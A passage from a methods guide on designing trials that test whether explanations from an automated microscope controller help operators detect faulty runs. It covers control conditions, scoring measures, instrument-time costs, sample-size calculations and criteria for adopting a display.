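- the raw data alone, meaning the image, the spectra, the measured positions and the instrument settings;
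- the raw data with the predicted value and its uncertainty;
- the raw data, prediction and uncertainty with the explanation;
- the raw data, prediction and uncertainty with an uninformative explanation of the same length.

Comparing the real explanation with an uninformative version shows whether operators benefit from its content or only feel reassured by having one. Lukassen and colleagues made their uninformative version by swapping in the explanation of a different forecast. The judges were right 48 per cent of the time with the real explanation, 46 per cent with the swapped one and 45 per cent with neither, differences small enough to be chance. They were slightly more confident with either explanation than with none. By contrast, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) report in *Beyond Satisfaction* that people learning chess puzzles did significantly better on tests after explanations they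 could act on than after uninformative ones.

On a microscope, a swapped explanation might mention a particle that isn't in the image, and operators would notice. A safer choice is text that is true at every step, such as "The controller compared the available positions and chose the one with the highest score," lengthened as needed.

Every operator should practise with each display they will use, and get no feedback on their scored decisions until the end. The organisers should randomise the order of displays and runs. In the egg-cooker trial, Chakraborty and colleagues did not do this and always showed the unexplained recommendations first. Across the trial, each recording should appear with every display, both with and without its fault, so that no display does better simply because it came with easier faults. No operator should see the same recording twice.

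The people who run the sessions and score the answers should not know which runs are faulty. When Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (*PACE-SIMS*, 2026) tested an agent on a mass spectrometer, they similarly hid the samples' compositions and mounting order from the agent until all the analysis was complete.

### Measuring decisions and their consequences

A full 17-minute nanoparticle run is too long to repeat many times, so a test can use clips of 30 spectra, which last two and a half minutes each. A fault can begin at a random point in the clip. The operator can check for a fault or override the controller at any time, and doing neither counts as continuing.

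| Measure | How to score it |
|---|---|
| Faults caught | Share of faulty runs in which the operator checks or overrides after the fault begins |
| False alarms | Share of healthy runs in which the operator checks or overrides |
| Time to detection | Seconds and spectra from the start of the fault to the operator's response, reported together with the share of faults missed |
| Instrument time lost | Minutes spent on reading, checks, restarts and useless measurements |
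| Quality of the final data | Prediction error on stored spectra the controller never received, once the replay has continued to the end |

An operator who checks every run catches every fault, so the first two measures only make sense together. Knowing why someone chose to check also helps. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking trial in which participants who chose to do more research then reported whether they did so because they thought the AI was wrong or because they needed more information.

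Instrument time combines the benefits and the costs. Suppose, as before, that a check takes 5 minutes, a restart takes 20, a missed fault wastes 60, and 5 per cent of pauses in real work involve a fault. If operators catch a share $h$ of faults, raise false alarms in a share $f$ of healthy cases and spend $r$ minutes reading, the average loss per pause is

$$0.05\,[\,60(1-h)+25h\,]+0.95\times5f+r.$$

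If operators catch 50 per cent of faults with 10 per cent false alarms, the loss is 2.60 minutes per pause, not counting reading time. A second display that helps them catch 70 per cent with the same false alarms lowers the loss to 2.25 minutes. This saves 21 seconds per pause, so operators who need 30 extra seconds to read the second display lose time overall. If its false alarms rise to 30 per cent, the loss is 3.20 minutes, which is worse than with the first display even though operators catch more faults.

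A trust questionnaire cannot replace these measures, because trust can rise whether a display helps operators find faults or hides them. In one of the forecasting tests, the judges' average confidence in their wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90 out of 5 when they had the most information. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, also warn against relying on participants' own ratings. A questionnaire can still show whether operators are likely to use the display.

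### How many operators a trial needs

Suppose operators catch 50 per cent of faults with the present display, and the facility wants to know whether an explanation raises this to 70 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference in either direction when none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting the improvement if it is real. If every decision is independent, the number of faulty runs needed with each display is

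$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}\approx93,$$

where $p_1=0.5$, $p_2=0.7$ and $\bar p$ is their average.

Decisions by the same person are not independent, because some operators are better than others. If each operator sees $m$ faulty runs with one display, and the correlation between one operator's results is $\rho$, the number of faulty runs needed grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With eight runs each and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.7, so the trial needs about 158 faulty runs per display, or 20 operators. Comparing two displays takes 40 operators, and comparing all four takes 80. Showing each operator more runs would reduce these numbers, but at this correlation each display would still need at least 10 operators.

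A facility has to guess the correlation until it has its own data. At the airport, an officer's score needed about 100 inserted images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which implies a correlation of about 0.02 between single results. With that correlation, 14 operators per display would be enough. But airport officers all have the same certified training, and microscope operators probably vary more. The airport figures also imply that a score based on eight faults would have a reliability of about 0.16, so a facility should not use such a trial to rank its staff.

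*Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes a study in a simulated chemical-plant control room with 92 participants in four groups of 23, so groups of this size are possible. The participants' average age was 25, and only some knew control-room work. A microscopy facility could also recruit trained students, but it would then learn less about its experienced operators.

### What a facility with six operators can learn

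A small facility can use a crossover design, in which every operator uses both displays, each with different recordings. Half the operators start with one display and half with the other. Each person's general ability affects both displays equally, so it cancels out in the comparison. With the same correlation of 0.1, the trial needs about $93\times0.9\approx84$ faulty runs per display, or 14 per operator on each display. Adding the same number of healthy runs gives each person 56 clips, which take about two hours and twenty minutes and fit into two sessions.

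A test with six operators could still reliably detect a large improvement, from 50 to 76 per cent, if each person judged only eight faulty runs per display. But these calculations assume that the display helps everyone about equally. If it helps some people much more than others, the result applies only to those six operators. Operators may also learn from the explanation how to recognise a trapped run and then spot one when no explanation is shown, which would make the difference between the displays look smaller than it is.

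Facilities can run a trial together to get a more general answer. With six operators at each of four sites, each operator would need only four faulty runs per display, provided that all the sites use the same recordings and scoring rules. The facilities could also see whether the benefit appears at every site.

Even without a comparison, testing a display with a few operators can reveal a serious flaw. If six operators all miss the same fault, probably fewer than 40 per cent of similar operators would notice it. Asking them afterwards what they were looking at may show how to fix the display.

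### Adopting, revising or dropping the display

The facility should write down its criteria before the trial, when nobody yet has a favourite result to defend. It makes sense to adopt a display if all of these hold:

- The explanation passed the tests of whether it follows the model and predicts the controller's choices.
- Operators caught more faults than with plain uncertainty and with the uninformative explanation, by more than chance would easily explain.
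- No dangerous type of fault became clearly harder to notice.
- The estimated loss of instrument time fell at the facility's real fault rate, with reading time included.

A display is worth revising if it helps operators catch some faults but hides others, or if it helps them catch more faults but takes too long to read. When an explanation makes unusual data look normal, Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning before it. The facility should test the revised display on new recordings, because operators may remember the old ones.

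The facility should drop the explanation if it fails the early tests and nobody can fix it, or if the trial rules out a benefit large enough to matter. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out such a benefit. Lukassen and colleagues treated effects of up to about five percentage points as negligible. In one comparison that found no significant difference, they estimated only a 35 per cent probability that the true effect was that small. If a facility's own result is as unclear, it can keep the simpler display and collect more data.

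The false-alarm rate will often remain uncertain, because telling a rate of 10 per cent from one of 17 per cent takes more than 370 healthy runs per display, so the facility should keep counting false alarms after adoption. It could also insert a simulated fault at about 3 per cent of live pauses, which is about one in every eight nanoparticle runs, as long as the software reveals that the fault is simulated before the operator changes anything on the instrument. Whenever the controller's software changes, the facility should repeat the tests of the explanation before operators rely on that explanation again.
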